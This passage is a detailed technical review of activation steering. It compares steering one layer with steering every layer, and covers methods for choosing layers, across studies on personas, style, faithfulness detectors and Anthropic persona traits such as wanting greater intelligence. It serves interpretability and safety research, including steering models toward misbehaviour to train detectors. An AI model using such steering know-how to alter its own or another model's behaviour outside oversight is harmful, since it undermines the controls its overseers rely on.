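Single-layer steering also did better when the prompt already contained the instruction. With token-specific strengths trained on likelihood, it beat full-layer steering on three of the four models. On Gemma-2-9b, it scored 93.1 against 87.6, with coherence of 94.6 against 80.0. The steering was plausibly too strong, because the vectors had been trained to replace the instruction but were applied at full strength alongside it.

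### Was the single layer a poor choice?

Heyman and Vandeputte did not search for the best single layer. For personas, they used the layers that Chen and colleagues had found most effective, which were layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 16 or 20 in Qwen2.5-7B, depending on the trait. Chen and colleagues had not tested Llama-3.2-3B, which Heyman and Vandeputte steered at layer 16 without reporting a search. The IFEval layers came from another earlier study. The earlier researchers had chosen both sets of layers for difference-in-means steering, and a trained vector might work better at a different layer.

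The choices of layer seem reasonable. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the persona layer was either the last layer at which the instruction itself made a large contribution or the one just after it. On AxBench, the single-layer methods steered layer 20. The benchmark's concepts were drawn from features of that same layer, which should, if anything, have favoured those methods.

Sinii and colleagues made a more direct check by training a steering vector at one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to maths problems. They compared these vectors with ones trained jointly at every layer under the same kind of reward, averaging scores over six maths benchmarks. Most single-layer vectors improved on the unsteered model, but none matched steering at every layer. So jointly trained vectors can outperform a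 vector at even the best single layer.

Full-layer steering outperformed single-layer steering when the model sampled each token at random according to its probabilities, but several single layers matched it under greedy decoding. Sinii and colleagues conclude that a vector at one layer can act on the right mechanisms but can't concentrate the model's predictions enough. A model that gives the right next step a probability of 60% will often take a wrong step under sampling, but with greedy decoding it always takes the right one, so raising the probability to 90% makes no difference.

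### A near tie when steering makes training data

Developers train detectors to flag harmful or unreliable responses, but well-behaved models produce few such responses to train on. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) generated examples by steering OLMo-2-7B towards misbehaviour, then trained a detector on them and tested it on real responses.

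They steered every layer in their main experiments and compared this with steering one layer for a single concept, unfaithfulness, which means contradicting or going beyond a supplied document. They used difference-in-means vectors, computed separately for each layer from 128 contrasting pairs and scaled to length 1. For full-layer steering, they tried seven strengths from 0.4 to 1.0. For single-layer steering, they chose four layers by how strongly the vectors aligned with validation examples, and tried six strengths from 7 to 19 at each.

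The measure was AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen unfaithful response than to a randomly chosen faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The best detector trained on examples from full-layer steering reached 0.697, at a strength of 0.7. The best one trained on examples from single-layer steering reached 0.692, at layer 6 with a strength of 9. Training on examples produced by prompting gave 0.620, and training on the original human-labelled examples gave 0.768. Each setting had only one training run, so the difference of about 0.005 between the two steering methods means very little.

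The best scores are nearly tied, but full-layer steering was evidently easier to get right in this comparison. All seven full-layer runs beat prompting, compared with 11 of the 24 single-layer runs in the published table. (The paper's text gives 12 of 24 for single-layer steering and 12 of 28 for full-layer steering, which doesn't match the seven runs listed for this kind of vector.) The median run scored 0.679 with every layer and 0.612 with one, though the medians depend on which steering strengths the researchers included. Single-layer steering also had more chances to produce a high score, with 24 runs against seven, and the reported maxima are scores on the test set. Choosing a layer by its test score is oracle selection, so the near tie overstates how well single-layer steering performs.

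The two best settings, a coefficient of 0.7 at every layer and one of 9 at a single layer, may have delivered similar total doses. OLMo-2-7B has 32 layers, so pushes of length 0.7 at every layer sum to a length of 4.0 if they are all at right angles and 22.4 if they all point the same way. By a rough calculation with the formula from the first section, they sum to 9 if their average cosine is about 0.13.

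Deshpande and colleagues also tested full-layer steering with the same vectors at their original lengths, and the steering seems to have been too strong. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.988 at a strength of 0.4 to 0.653 at 0.7 for hallucination, and from 0.693 at 0.4 to 0.569 at 1.0 for unfaithfulness. In both cases, the weakest strength they tried worked best. Difference-in-means vectors tend to get longer with depth, partly because they accumulate the contributions of earlier layers, and scaling them all to length 1 removes that growth.

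Even with vectors of equal length, the best strength for a single layer tended to rise with depth, from 9 at layer 6 to 15 at layer 17 and 19 at layer 25, the largest strength tested. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), which tests steering a model to answer in a particular language, found the same pattern. A strength of 1 was enough at early layers, a strength of 5 worked best around layer 20, and strong steering at early layers badly damaged the text. A single strength shared by every layer may therefore be too high for early layers and too low for late ones.

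AUROC also measures how well the detectors work rather than how well steering controls the model. Across the full-layer runs for unfaithfulness, stronger misbehaviour was associated with worse detectors (a correlation of −0.57), because strong steering made the examples less coherent and less varied. So even if steering every layer controlled the model better than steering one, this test might not show it.

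### Turning trained weights into vectors

In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) derived steering vectors from changes to a model's weights. They first trained three LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the weights, each for a different style: explaining things through laboured analogies, answering in bullet points, and using ornate, archaic language.

The conversion relies on a derivative. Let s be the strength of the adapter, where 0 leaves the model unchanged and 1 applies the adapter in full. For small s, the output of a layer is approximately

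h'(x, s) ≈ h(x) + s · ∂h'/∂s (x, 0)

where x is the layer's input. The last term has the form of a steering vector multiplied by a coefficient, except that it depends on x. Kunda and colleagues remove that dependence by averaging the derivative over many prompts. Two errors remain, one because the true effect of the adapter isn't a straight line in s, and the other because the average doesn't suit every input. The bound on the first error grows with the square of s.

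They differentiate each layer with respect to its own weights while holding its input fixed, so each vector represents only what that layer's adapter adds. Steering every layer therefore avoids the double counting that affects difference-in-means vectors. To combine several habits, they either add the adapters together (task arithmetic) or use their own method, HeRD-Merging. HeRD-Merging adds trained correction terms, chosen partly to keep the straight-line approximation accurate.

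They tested every combination of the three habits on 100 prompts and used a classifier trained for each habit to check whether a response showed it. The table gives the percentage of responses that showed each habit when the steering targeted it, using HeRD-Merging.

| Model | Layers steered | Analogies | Bullet points | Ornate language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | One | 42.2 | 74.2 | 77.8 | 64.7 |
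| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Every | 66.0 | 89.8 | 87.8 | 81.2 |
| Mistral-7B | One | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 42.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Every | 0.3 | 64.7 | 41.2 | 35.4 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | One | 0.5 | 60.1 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Every | 0.3 | 56.9 | 45.6 | 34.3 |

Qwen improved on all three habits. Most of Mistral's loss came from analogies, which almost disappeared, and the confidence intervals for that habit are far apart. Gemma used more ornate language but slightly fewer bullet points, so its average rose only a little. Task arithmetic gave the same pattern, with the average rising from 55.4 to 76.4 on Qwen, falling from 40.7 to 32.6 on Mistral and barely changing on Gemma.

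When Kunda and colleagues merged the adapters into Mistral's weights at every layer, without converting them to vectors, the average was 78.9 and analogies appeared in 76.0% of the relevant responses. Changing every layer was therefore not in itself a bad way to control Mistral, but converting the adapters to vectors lost most of that control. This may be because the approximation errors from every layer add up. Training also fitted the adapters at all layers together, but the derivatives describe the model at s = 0, with no steering, so the vectors may fit poorly once earlier layers have changed the stream.

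Kunda and colleagues also measured how widely each set of vectors spread its strength over the layers. They used the effective number of layers, 1/Σp_ℓ², where p_ℓ is layer ℓ's share of the total squared length. A set that divides its strength equally among ten layers scores 10. The averages were 7.4 for Qwen, 11.1 for Mistral and 20.3 for Gemma. These scores don't predict which models benefit, since Mistral has the middle score and is the one that got worse. Three models are also too few to establish a pattern.

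The comparison of layers is less controlled than it appears in the table. One version used adapters trained for the chosen layer, while the other used adapters trained for all layers. Both used a coefficient of 1, with no search for a better value. Kunda and colleagues report no coherence score, although their examples show that steering could make the text incoherent. One of the rival single-layer methods made Mistral answer a question in invented words.

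They chose the single layer by how well its activations separated examples with a habit from examples without it. In *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), a layer picked by a similar score gave a median of 83% of the improvement that the best layer gave. If that held for Qwen, steering the best layer would have averaged at most about 78%, still a little below the 81.2% from steering every layer. Most of Qwen's apparent gain from steering every layer could then be due to an imperfect choice of the single layer.

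### What separates the results

| Comparison | Vectors used at every layer | How strength was set | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heyman and Vandeputte, personas | Trained jointly | Matched by coherence | Sampled |
| Heyman and Vandeputte, IFEval | Trained jointly | Fixed at 1 | Greedy |
| Sinii and colleagues, maths | Trained jointly | Learned in training | Both |
| Deshpande and colleagues, unfaithfulness | Computed separately | Searched for each method | Sampled |
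| Kunda and colleagues, style | Derived from jointly trained adapters | Fixed at 1 | Greedy |

The clearest benefits of steering every layer came from vectors trained to work together. Separately computed vectors can fail badly in combination. *CircuitSteer* (2026) selected and aligned vectors across several layers, which reduced unwanted behaviour while keeping the text fluent. Ordinary contrastive activation addition at the same layers did not improve the behaviour, and fluency collapsed. But Deshpande and colleagues got good results from separately computed vectors at every layer after making the vectors equal in length. Part of the benefit of joint training may therefore be that it sets a suitable strength at each layer, which can also be done in other ways. Heyman and Vandeputte's experiment could test this with one more condition that uses separately trained vectors at every layer,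 with strength matched by coherence.

How much we can learn from each result also depends on how the study set the steering strength. Heyman and Vandeputte's persona test is the most informative, because each method could use the strength that suited it and both were compared at the same loss of coherence. When the coefficient is fixed at 1, a method may do poorly only because that strength doesn't suit it. This could explain Mistral's losses in Kunda and colleagues' study and the failure of constant single-layer steering on IFEval.

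The task also matters. A persona or style can show in almost every sentence, so a steady push throughout the network suits it, whereas a formatting rule may depend on a few tokens. Decoding varies along with the task, so their effects are hard to separate. Full-layer steering won every persona comparison, all of which used sampling, and both reversals on Mistral occurred under greedy decoding. But full-layer steering also had its widest margins under greedy decoding, about 50 points for constant steering on IFEval. Only Sinii and colleagues compared sampling and greedy decoding with the same vectors, and the advantage of full-layer steering largely disappeared under greedy decoding. Chang and Yasin also used greedy decoding, so the persona results may overstate what steering every layer would add in an experiment like theirs.

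None of these studies steered a model towards a particular fact. The closest is Heyman and Vandeputte's hallucination trait, which scores a model higher for making things up. One of Kunda and colleagues' prompts was a question about which programmes the British broadcaster Channel 5 showed in 2002, but the classifier checked only the style of the answer. Heyman and Vandeputte told their coherence judge that a completely incorrect answer can still score 100, so a steered model that fluently named MIT would score as well as one that named Harvard.

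## Finding the best single layer, for a task or for each input

A badly chosen layer makes single-layer steering look weaker than it is. Researchers can search for a better layer by trying them all, predicting one for each input, or ranking the layers before steering at any of them.

### Trying every layer

The usual method is a layer sweep. The experimenter builds a steering vector for each layer, steers at one layer at a time, measures the effect on a set of validation examples, and chooses the layer with the best average result. Because the best steering strength differs between layers, a thorough sweep also includes several strengths at each layer. The sweep in *Sweep Less, Steer More* covers 22 layers at five strengths, or 110 combinations for each behaviour and model.

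A two-stage search takes less compute. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, the first stage steers each layer at strengths of +1 and −1 and finds the layer where the two results differ most. The second stage tests the nine layers centred on that one, at nine strengths from −2 to 2, and keeps the layer with the largest combined gain from steering towards the behaviour and away from it. This search may miss a layer outside those nine that would have done better at a strength the first stage didn't try.

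Sweeps become impractical for choosing several layers to steer. A 32-layer model has 32 choices of one layer, 4,960 choices of three, and more than four billion subsets in all. *LayerNavigator* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to rank layers by a score instead.

### A model in which inputs need different layers

The layer that steers best on average may still be the wrong choice for many inputs. Gadgil and colleagues proved this by constructing a tiny model with four possible input tokens. Layer 1 represents each token as two numbers, layer 2 replaces negative numbers with zero, and layer 3 computes the output scores.

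Call the two numbers at layer 2 a and b. The measure of the wanted behaviour then simplifies to

u = 2a − 1 + g(b)

where g(b) falls from 0 to −3 as b rises from 0 to 4, stays at −3 until b reaches 12, and then climbs by 0.75 per unit. It is back at 0 when b is 16 and reaches 3 when b is 20. Middling values of b therefore lower the score.

The difference-in-means vector is (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2. Both raise a by 1, which adds 2 to the score, but they move b in opposite directions. The first token starts at (1, −32). Steering at layer 1 takes b to −38, but layer 2 turns both −32 and −38 into zero, so only the gain from a remains. Steering at layer 2 raises b from 0 to 4, which lowers the score by 3. The second token starts at (1, 16). Steering at layer 1 lowers b to 10 and the score by 3, while steering at layer 2 raises b to 20 and the score by 3.

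| Token | Starting point | Unsteered score | Steered at layer 1 | Steered at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −32) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 16) | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | (0, −8) | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| 4 | (0, 16) | −1 | −2 | 4 |

For all four tokens, steering at the wrong layer is worse than not steering. The result depends on the dip in g. Gadgil and colleagues point out that layer 2 would always be the better choice if the behaviour were a linear function of the output scores. They also picked the numbers by hand, so the example proves that inputs can need different layers but doesn't show how often they do.

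### Thirteen behaviours in two models

Gadgil and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, which has 40. They used 13 sets of 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Each set covers one behaviour, such as narcissism or willingness to accept a new goal. Each question has two answers, one showing the target behaviour and the other its opposite.

Their measure, steerability, is the slope of a line. For each question they computed

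m = log p(target answer) − log p(opposite answer)

at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the seven values of m. A slope of 1.5 means that raising the strength by 1 multiplies the odds of the target answer by about 4.5. A negative slope means that steering pushes the model the wrong way. The measure captures how smoothly steering shifts the odds, but a model can have a steep slope on a question and still prefer the opposite answer at every strength.

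With CAA vectors, steering each question at its own best layer raised average steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen, compared with the best fixed layer for each behaviour. The best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. About 24 of Llama's 32 layers and 35 of Qwen's 40 were best for at least one training question.

These gains come from oracle selection, which requires knowing the target answer. To avoid this requirement, Gadgil and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the best layer from the prompt's text. For each behaviour, they tried every layer on 40% of the questions to find the best one for each question, then trained a separate network on the results. Finding these layers takes no more steering than an ordinary sweep, which already runs every question at every layer but keeps only the average.

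The predictor achieved a modest part of the possible gain. With CAA, it raised average steerability from 1.259 to 1.502 in Llama (19%) and from 1.493 to 1.675 in Qwen (12%). The share of questions on which steering moved the model in the intended direction rose from 75% to 85% in Llama and from 83% to 85% in Qwen.

On two further tests with free-text answers, one of truthfulness and one of safety, the predictor picked the best layer about 45% and 40% of the time. But steering at a layer slightly worse than the best can still help. When Gadgil and colleagues steered each multiple-choice question at its second- or third-best layer, average steerability was higher than at the fixed layer, though at the fourth-best it was lower.

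Changing the vector made more difference than changing the layer. Learn to Steer (L2S), which computes a new vector for each input, scored 2.098 in Llama even at a fixed layer. Choosing the layer for each input raised the score to 2.363.

The truthfulness test is the closest of these to steering towards facts. It compares the probability of a supplied true answer with that of a supplied false one, for questions such as why veins appear blue. Choosing the layer for each input raised steerability in three of four combinations of model and vector method, and steerability fell slightly in the fourth, within the margin of error. But the test can't detect near misses, because a steered model can give the true answer a higher probability than the supplied false one and still write a different falsehood when answering freely.

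### Steering at two or three predicted layers

Gadgil and colleagues also steered at the two or three layers that the predictor ranked highest, starting with the earliest. On the multiple-choice questions, this helped with some methods of making the vectors but not with others.

| Average steerability | Fixed layer | One predicted layer | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CAA | 1.259 | 1.502 | 1.746 | 1.611 |
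| Qwen-1.5-14B, CAA | 1.493 | 1.675 | 2.094 | 2.061 |
| Llama-2-7B, L2S | 2.098 | 2.363 | 1.192 | 1.062 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B, L2S | 1.888 | 2.071 | 1.146 | 1.029 |

With CAA, steering two layers worked best. With L2S, adding a second layer roughly halved steerability, leaving it well below the result for a fixed single layer. Excessive steering strength could explain this drop. L2S vectors already had a strong effect at one layer, and steering a second layer just as strongly may have taken the model past the point where more steering shifts the odds further.

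L2S gained from every added layer in the free-text tests, which complicates that explanation. In Qwen, its steerability on the safety test rose from 6.378 with one layer to 7.822 with two and 9.716 with three. CAA also gained in most cases, although its safety score in Llama fell. A free-text answer has many tokens to influence, which may leave more room for stronger steering. Nelwan and Wicaksono's multi-layer successor also learns how many layers to steer.

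### Ranking layers by how well they separate examples

Predicting a layer for each input still requires a sweep to train the predictor. A cheaper idea is to rank layers using the activations that the experimenter has already collected to build the vectors. *Sweep Less, Steer More* does this with a separation score, d′. The experimenter places each example on the line that runs through the averages of the two classes, those showing the behaviour and those showing its opposite. Then

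d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(var⁺ + var⁻))

If the two averages are 2 units apart and each class has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4. A high d′ means the classes barely overlap.

The researchers tested the score on five behaviours in three models of eight or nine billion parameters. They compared the layers with the highest d′ against the best layer from a full sweep, and calculated the fraction of its improvement that each choice recovered. The full sweep took 110 steered runs, while using only the top layer took five and trying the top three on validation examples took 15.

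| Activations used to build the vector | Median recovered, top layer | Median recovered, best of top three |
|---|---|---|
| Answer letter in multiple choice | 83% | 97% |
| Average over a free-text response | 89% | 100% |
| Last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

The ranking works well for three of the four kinds of vector, but it fails for those built from the last token of the response. In Gemma-2-9B, steering at the layer with the highest d′ left the hallucination score at 0.24, the same as without steering, while the best layer raised it to 0.74. In Qwen3.5-9B, the best of the three top-ranked layers reached 0.52 for sycophancy, compared with 0.84 for the best layer overall. Perhaps the last token separates the two classes by how a response ends, which would help little in steering the rest of it.

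The top layer also fell far short in some other cases, which the medians don't show. For hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered only about 27% of the possible gain on multiple choice. Each result comes from 50 multiple-choice or 32 free-text test examples, so the individual figures are rough.

LayerNavigator combines separation with a second property:

S = D + C

D is the variation between the two classes along the steering direction, divided by the total variation along it. When the classes are the same size and both measures are computed from the same activations, D equals d′²/(d′² + 4), so D and d′ rank layers identically. A d′ of 4 gives a D of 0.8. C, which measures consistency, is the average cosine between the steering vector and the difference within each pair of examples, so it is high when the differences all point the same way.

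In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Le and Le (2026) checked LayerNavigator against a full sweep of layers. For difference-in-means vectors, its choice was within two layers of the best one in eight of nine combinations of model and behaviour, and 23 layers away in the ninth. Rewording the questions used to build the vectors usually made its choices worse.

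Similar measures can select a set of layers. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) keeps the layers where the steering vector classifies its own training examples well enough. *Selective Steering* (2026) keeps the layers where the averages of the two classes fall on opposite sides of zero along the steering direction. In its tests, steering every layer was surprisingly competitive with this selection but less dependable.

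### Separable does not mean steerable

A layer can separate two classes well and still be useless for steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) trained a classifier on the activations of Gemma-2-2B, using simple completion tasks such as arithmetic and geography. The classifier identified the class with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect.

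Billa instead uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into token scores to the activations at an earlier layer, and counts how often the right token ranks first. For four of five kinds of task, steering at the layer with the highest count had at least 99.7% of the effect of steering at the best layer. For geography, the highest count was at layer 25, where steering had 0.1% of the effect it had at layer 22, the best layer. The method also needs a known answer that fits in one token, so it can't be used for behaviours like sycophancy.

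Nguyen and colleagues object to separability for a different reason. Difference-in-means steering averages the differences within pairs, so they argue that a score should describe those differences rather than the two classes. Their method, TopoSteer, treats each difference as a point and measures the length of the shortest network of lines that connects all the points. It ranks layers higher when the points are more widely spread.

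They prove that this can reverse a ranking by separability. Suppose the class averages stay fixed while the variation within each class grows by a factor σ. The length of the network grows in proportion to σ, but

D = B / (B + σ²W)

where B is the variation between classes and W the variation within them at σ = 1. If B and W are equal, doubling σ doubles TopoSteer's score and cuts D from 0.5 to 0.2. The proof establishes that the scores can disagree, but not that the more spread-out layer steers better. One might expect the opposite, because an average represents its members less well when they vary more.

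So the case for TopoSteer rests on its results, which are mixed. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on six persona tasks in five models, steering one, two or three layers at a time. In the 15 comparisons with simultaneous steering, the main version did better than LayerNavigator in seven, worse in seven and the same in one. A variant that first scales every difference to length 1 did better in ten and worse in four. This weakens their criticism that LayerNavigator's consistency term ignores the lengths of the differences.

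Much of the variant's advantage came from one model, Qwen2.5-3B. For conscientiousness, LayerNavigator chose layers 21–23, and the average probability of the intended answer was 51.58%. The variant chose layers 33–35 and reached 84.86%. Both used a coefficient of 1, but difference-in-means vectors tend to be longer in later layers, so the later layers may have been steered more strongly. Testing a range of strengths at both sets of layers would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of layers.

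The same experiments give some support to the objection. For single-layer steering, choosing the layer by separability alone did worse than choosing it at random in three of the five models. *Sweep Less, Steer More* got much better results from separability, but it tried five strengths at each chosen layer and excluded the first ten layers, and either difference could have helped.

Other evidence favours choosing a layer by agreement between the pairs rather than by spread. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ranked layers by the average cosine between the differences, measured just before the model starts to respond, then searched only the top 15 layers for the best combination of layer and strength. This cut the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best result by 39.8% on average across three model families. Several scores can shorten a sweep,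 but none has yet proved reliable enough to replace it.

### When a weak result comes from the wrong layer

Robertson and colleagues argue that poor results at a fixed layer often come from a bad choice of layer and strength, even though a good single-layer intervention exists. But even the best setting they found tended to work less well when the differences between paired examples pointed in different directions for different questions.

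Researchers often steer at the middle layer by default. In an example from Billa, steering Gemma-2-2B from London towards Paris had no effect at layer 13, the middle of the network, but at layer 22 it made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France". Someone who tried only the middle layer might have concluded that steering one layer isn't enough to change the answer.

Even a full sweep can give a misleading result if it picks one layer for all inputs. When Gadgil and colleagues repeated their multiple-choice test on Qwen3-32B, CAA at the best fixed layer moved answers in the intended direction on 52% of questions, with an average steerability of 0.229. When they predicted a layer for each question, those figures rose to 78% and 0.985.

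Chang and Yasin's experiment did not include a single-layer comparison, and adding one would raise the same problem. They tuned strengths for each question, so a single-layer method that had to use one layer for all 260 questions would be at a disadvantage. A method that could try all 26 layers on every question and keep the best answer would have far more chances than full-layer steering, which got five trials. A fair test would let the single-layer method choose both layer and strength for each question, within the same five trials.

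## Adding layers one at a time on the same questions

To test whether steering more than one layer helps, Nelwan and Wicaksono steered the same questions with the same difference-in-means vectors at one to five layers, and also at all 32. The best number of layers depended on how they chose the layers and how strongly they steered at each one.

### Six traits in two models

The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model from Cohere. The questions came from Anthropic's persona datasets and covered six traits: claiming to be conscious, Christian belief, wanting to create allies, wanting a large impact on the world, conscientiousness and wanting greater intelligence. Each question presents a statement and asks for a yes or no. The right answer is the one that matches the trait, regardless of whether it is true. For the Christianity trait, the right answer is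 yes to "Jesus Christ is my lord and savior" and no to "Christianity is ridiculous."

For each trait, 700 questions supplied the vectors, 200 trained a layer predictor and 100 served as the test. The main measure is the change in the probability of the right answer, counting only "yes" and "no":

Δp(S) = P(right answer, steered at the layers in S) − P(right answer, unsteered)

Every chosen layer received its own vector, with a coefficient of either 1 or 1/√K, where K is the number of layers.

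Many questions left no room for improvement. Without steering, Llama-3 already gave the right answer a probability of at least 99% on 42% of the test questions, and Aya did so on 80%. For one trait, only eight of Aya's 100 test questions left room for improvement, so Aya's results for that trait are much less certain.

### Fixed sets and sets chosen for each question

Nelwan and Wicaksono tried two rules that choose one fixed set of layers for each trait. The LayerNavigator rule picks the layers with the highest LayerNavigator scores. The answer-scored rule picks the layers with the highest average Δp when each is steered alone on the test questions. This rule uses the test answers, so it can't be used in practice.

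Their oracle selection instead picks a new set of layers for each question. It steers each layer alone on that question and takes the K layers with the largest effects. With three layers, they could also test every possible set, and the best one beat the set chosen by ranking by at most about 2.6 percentage points for any trait and model.

Their predictor learned to imitate the oracle's ranking from the question text alone. The table gives the average probability of the right answer on Llama-3's consciousness questions, with a coefficient of 1 at each layer. Without steering, the average was 81.7%.

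| Layers steered | LayerNavigator set | Answer-scored fixed set | Oracle selection | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.5 | 89.2 | 91.1 | 90.6 |
| 2 | 91.7 | 88.7 | 96.0 | 95.1 |
| 3 | 81.9 | 73.6 | 97.6 | 96.2 |

On the answer-scored set alone, steering one layer looks best and steering three looks worse than steering none. With the oracle or the predictor, steering three layers looks best, even though the model and vectors are the same.

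The answer-scored set did badly because it damaged answers that were already right. With three layers, it raised the right answer by an average of 23.8 points on the 47 questions with room to improve. The overall average still fell by 8.1 points, so the set must have lowered the right answer by about 36 points on the other 53. It got worse with more layers, falling to about 64% with four and 57% with five.

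Nelwan and Wicaksono describe the answer-scored set as an upper bound for any fixed set, but in their own results with three layers, the LayerNavigator set did better on four of Llama-3's six traits. The answer-scored rule ranks layers by how well each works alone, and three layers that work well separately may steer the model too strongly when combined. Nobody searched for the best fixed set of three, which might have done considerably better than the set either rule chose.

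### Answers gained and lost

Nelwan and Wicaksono also counted how many written answers steering changed from wrong to right and how many it changed from right to wrong. The counts cover 2,400 test cases across both models and both coefficients.

| Layers steered | LayerNavigator: gained / lost | Answer-scored: gained / lost | Oracle: gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 / 12 | 140 / 12 | 146 / 0 |
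| 2 | 100 / 11 | 201 / 35 | 203 / 0 |
| 3 | 150 / 40 | 223 / 96 | 228 / 0 |
| 4 | 169 / 45 | 227 / 189 | 232 / 0 |
| 5 | 192 / 120 | 228 / 249 | 233 / 0 |

The net gain peaked at two layers for the answer-scored sets and at four for LayerNavigator's. The answer-scored sets gained almost no right answers after the third layer but kept losing others, and with five layers they lost more than they gained.

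The oracle's count rises with each added layer, but the rule makes a drop unlikely. Some of the earliest layers have almost no effect, so the oracle can add one of these when another active layer would do harm. In the exhaustive search for three layers, the best set included such a layer on 33% of Llama-3's questions with room to improve and 61% of Aya's. Many "three-layer" results therefore come from only one or two active layers.

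Of 206 test cases in which the unsteered model strongly favoured the wrong answer, 155 stayed wrong under every rule for choosing the layers.

### All 32 layers

In their appendices, Nelwan and Wicaksono report steering all 32 layers. The table compares this with steering Llama-3 at single layers, each with a coefficient of 1. The measure is again the average probability of the right answer.

| Trait | Unsteered | 32 layers, coefficient 1 | 32 layers, coefficient 1/√32 | Best fixed layer | Best layer for each question |
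|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 81.7 | 50.5 | 90.0 | 89.2 | 91.1 |
| Christianity | 68.9 | 57.0 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 81.1 |
| Allies | 81.2 | 50.0 | 92.9 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Impact | 77.3 | 50.0 | 85.2 | 83.1 | 87.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 82.1 | 50.5 | 90.0 | 87.3 | 89.6 |
| Greater intelligence | 74.2 | 50.0 | 85.6 | 83.4 | 84.7 |

At full strength, five of the six averages fall to almost exactly 50%. About half of the right answers are yes and half are no, so a model that gave the same answer to everything would get this score. The published examples suggest that the answer was yes. On the statement "My experiences are going on", where yes is right, steering every layer raised the probability of the right answer from about 0% to 99%, while the three-layer sets reached at most 56%. On "I do not believe in God or follow the tenets of any religion", where no is right, steering every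 layer lowered the probability of the right answer from 15% to 7%. Asked to explain its answer, the model wrote a row of exclamation marks. A model that always said yes would also get the first statement right, so the 99% doesn't by itself show that full-layer steering worked.

Cutting the coefficient to 1/√32, or about 0.18, reversed the result. Steering every layer then beat the best fixed layer on five of six traits, although it required no choice of layer. On three traits, it also beat choosing the best layer separately for each question. The perplexity of the model's explanations rose more than with one fixed layer (by 14.4 rather than about 2 on the allies questions), so some of the control came with a loss of fluency. Nelwan and Wicaksono didn't tune either coefficient, and a single layer might have done better with a larger one. Even so, this is good evidence that the failure at full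 strength came from steering too strongly rather than from steering every layer.

Steering all 32 layers barely affected Aya with either coefficient, changing the average by 1.2 points at most. Few of its questions had room to improve, but that can't fully explain this, because steering three layers raised its conscientiousness score by 12.6 points. Perhaps the effects of steering different layers cancel out. On one of Aya's consciousness questions, steering layers 14, 15 and 16 raised the right answer from 25% to 88%, steering layers 18, 19 and 24 lowered it to 4%, and steering all 32 lowered it to 12%.

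### Why a neighbouring layer adds little that is new

The steering vectors from neighbouring layers point in similar directions. Between layers 13 and 19, where steering had most of its effect, the average cosine similarity was 0.61 in Aya and 0.65 in Llama-3, and some adjacent pairs reached 0.85 in Aya and 0.92 in Llama-3. Steering a second layer in this band mostly repeats the push from the first.

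Steering a second layer with a similar vector still strengthens the effect. Nelwan and Wicaksono measured the synergy between pairs of layers, which usually means the effect of steering both minus the sum of their separate effects. The synergy was only a few thousandths, while the separate effects were around a hundred times larger. On that definition, synergy near zero means that the two effects nearly add up, although they conclude that similar vectors "do not stack". This would also explain why the oracle's simple ranking does almost as well as testing every set of three. If effects add up, the best set consists of the layers with the largest individual effects.

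In Llama-3, pairs with more similar vectors tended to have lower synergy (a correlation of about −0.5), so redundancy reduces the benefit a little. Aya showed no clear relationship.

A third active layer could still help a lot. When the best set of three had no inactive layer, the third raised the right answer by an average of 8.0 points in Llama-3 and 7.3 in Aya. But much of the benefit of extra layers seems to come from the greater total steering strength. On Llama-3's questions with room to improve, the best single layer raised the right answer by roughly 18 points, averaged over the six traits. The best three raised it by 32.5 points with a coefficient of 1, but by only 23.6 with 1/√3. Even with the smaller coefficient, the total strength is greater than with one layer. Testing whether the extra layers contribute anything else would require steering a single layer at the same total strength.

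The redundancy is mostly between nearby layers. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), the similarity between a steering direction and its counterpart at another layer fell from about 0.5 two layers away to near chance eight layers away, in all four models tested. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Gemma-2-9B for features, which are directions that a separate network extracts from the activations. The features most similar to a key feature in layer 28 were in adjacent layers, and more distant features tended to be less similar and have weaker steering effects.

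However, different vectors can have similar effects, and the same vector can work at several layers. Adding the layer-28 feature at earlier layers steered Gemma about as well as adding it at layer 28. The similar final shifts that Sinii and colleagues found formed two clusters, one for vectors injected at layers 0–17 and one for layers 18–26. The cosine between two vectors is therefore only a rough guide to whether steering at both layers is redundant.

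### Pushes in the wrong direction

A vector for Christian belief should make "yes" more likely for "Jesus Christ is my lord and savior" and "no" more likely for "Christianity is ridiculous". But the answer-scored sets pushed Llama-3 towards "yes" in both cases. On every trait where they made the right answer less likely for questions that called for "no", they made it more likely, by roughly 10 to 19 points, for questions that called for "yes". A larger dose alone would not explain why the results for the two groups moved in opposite directions.

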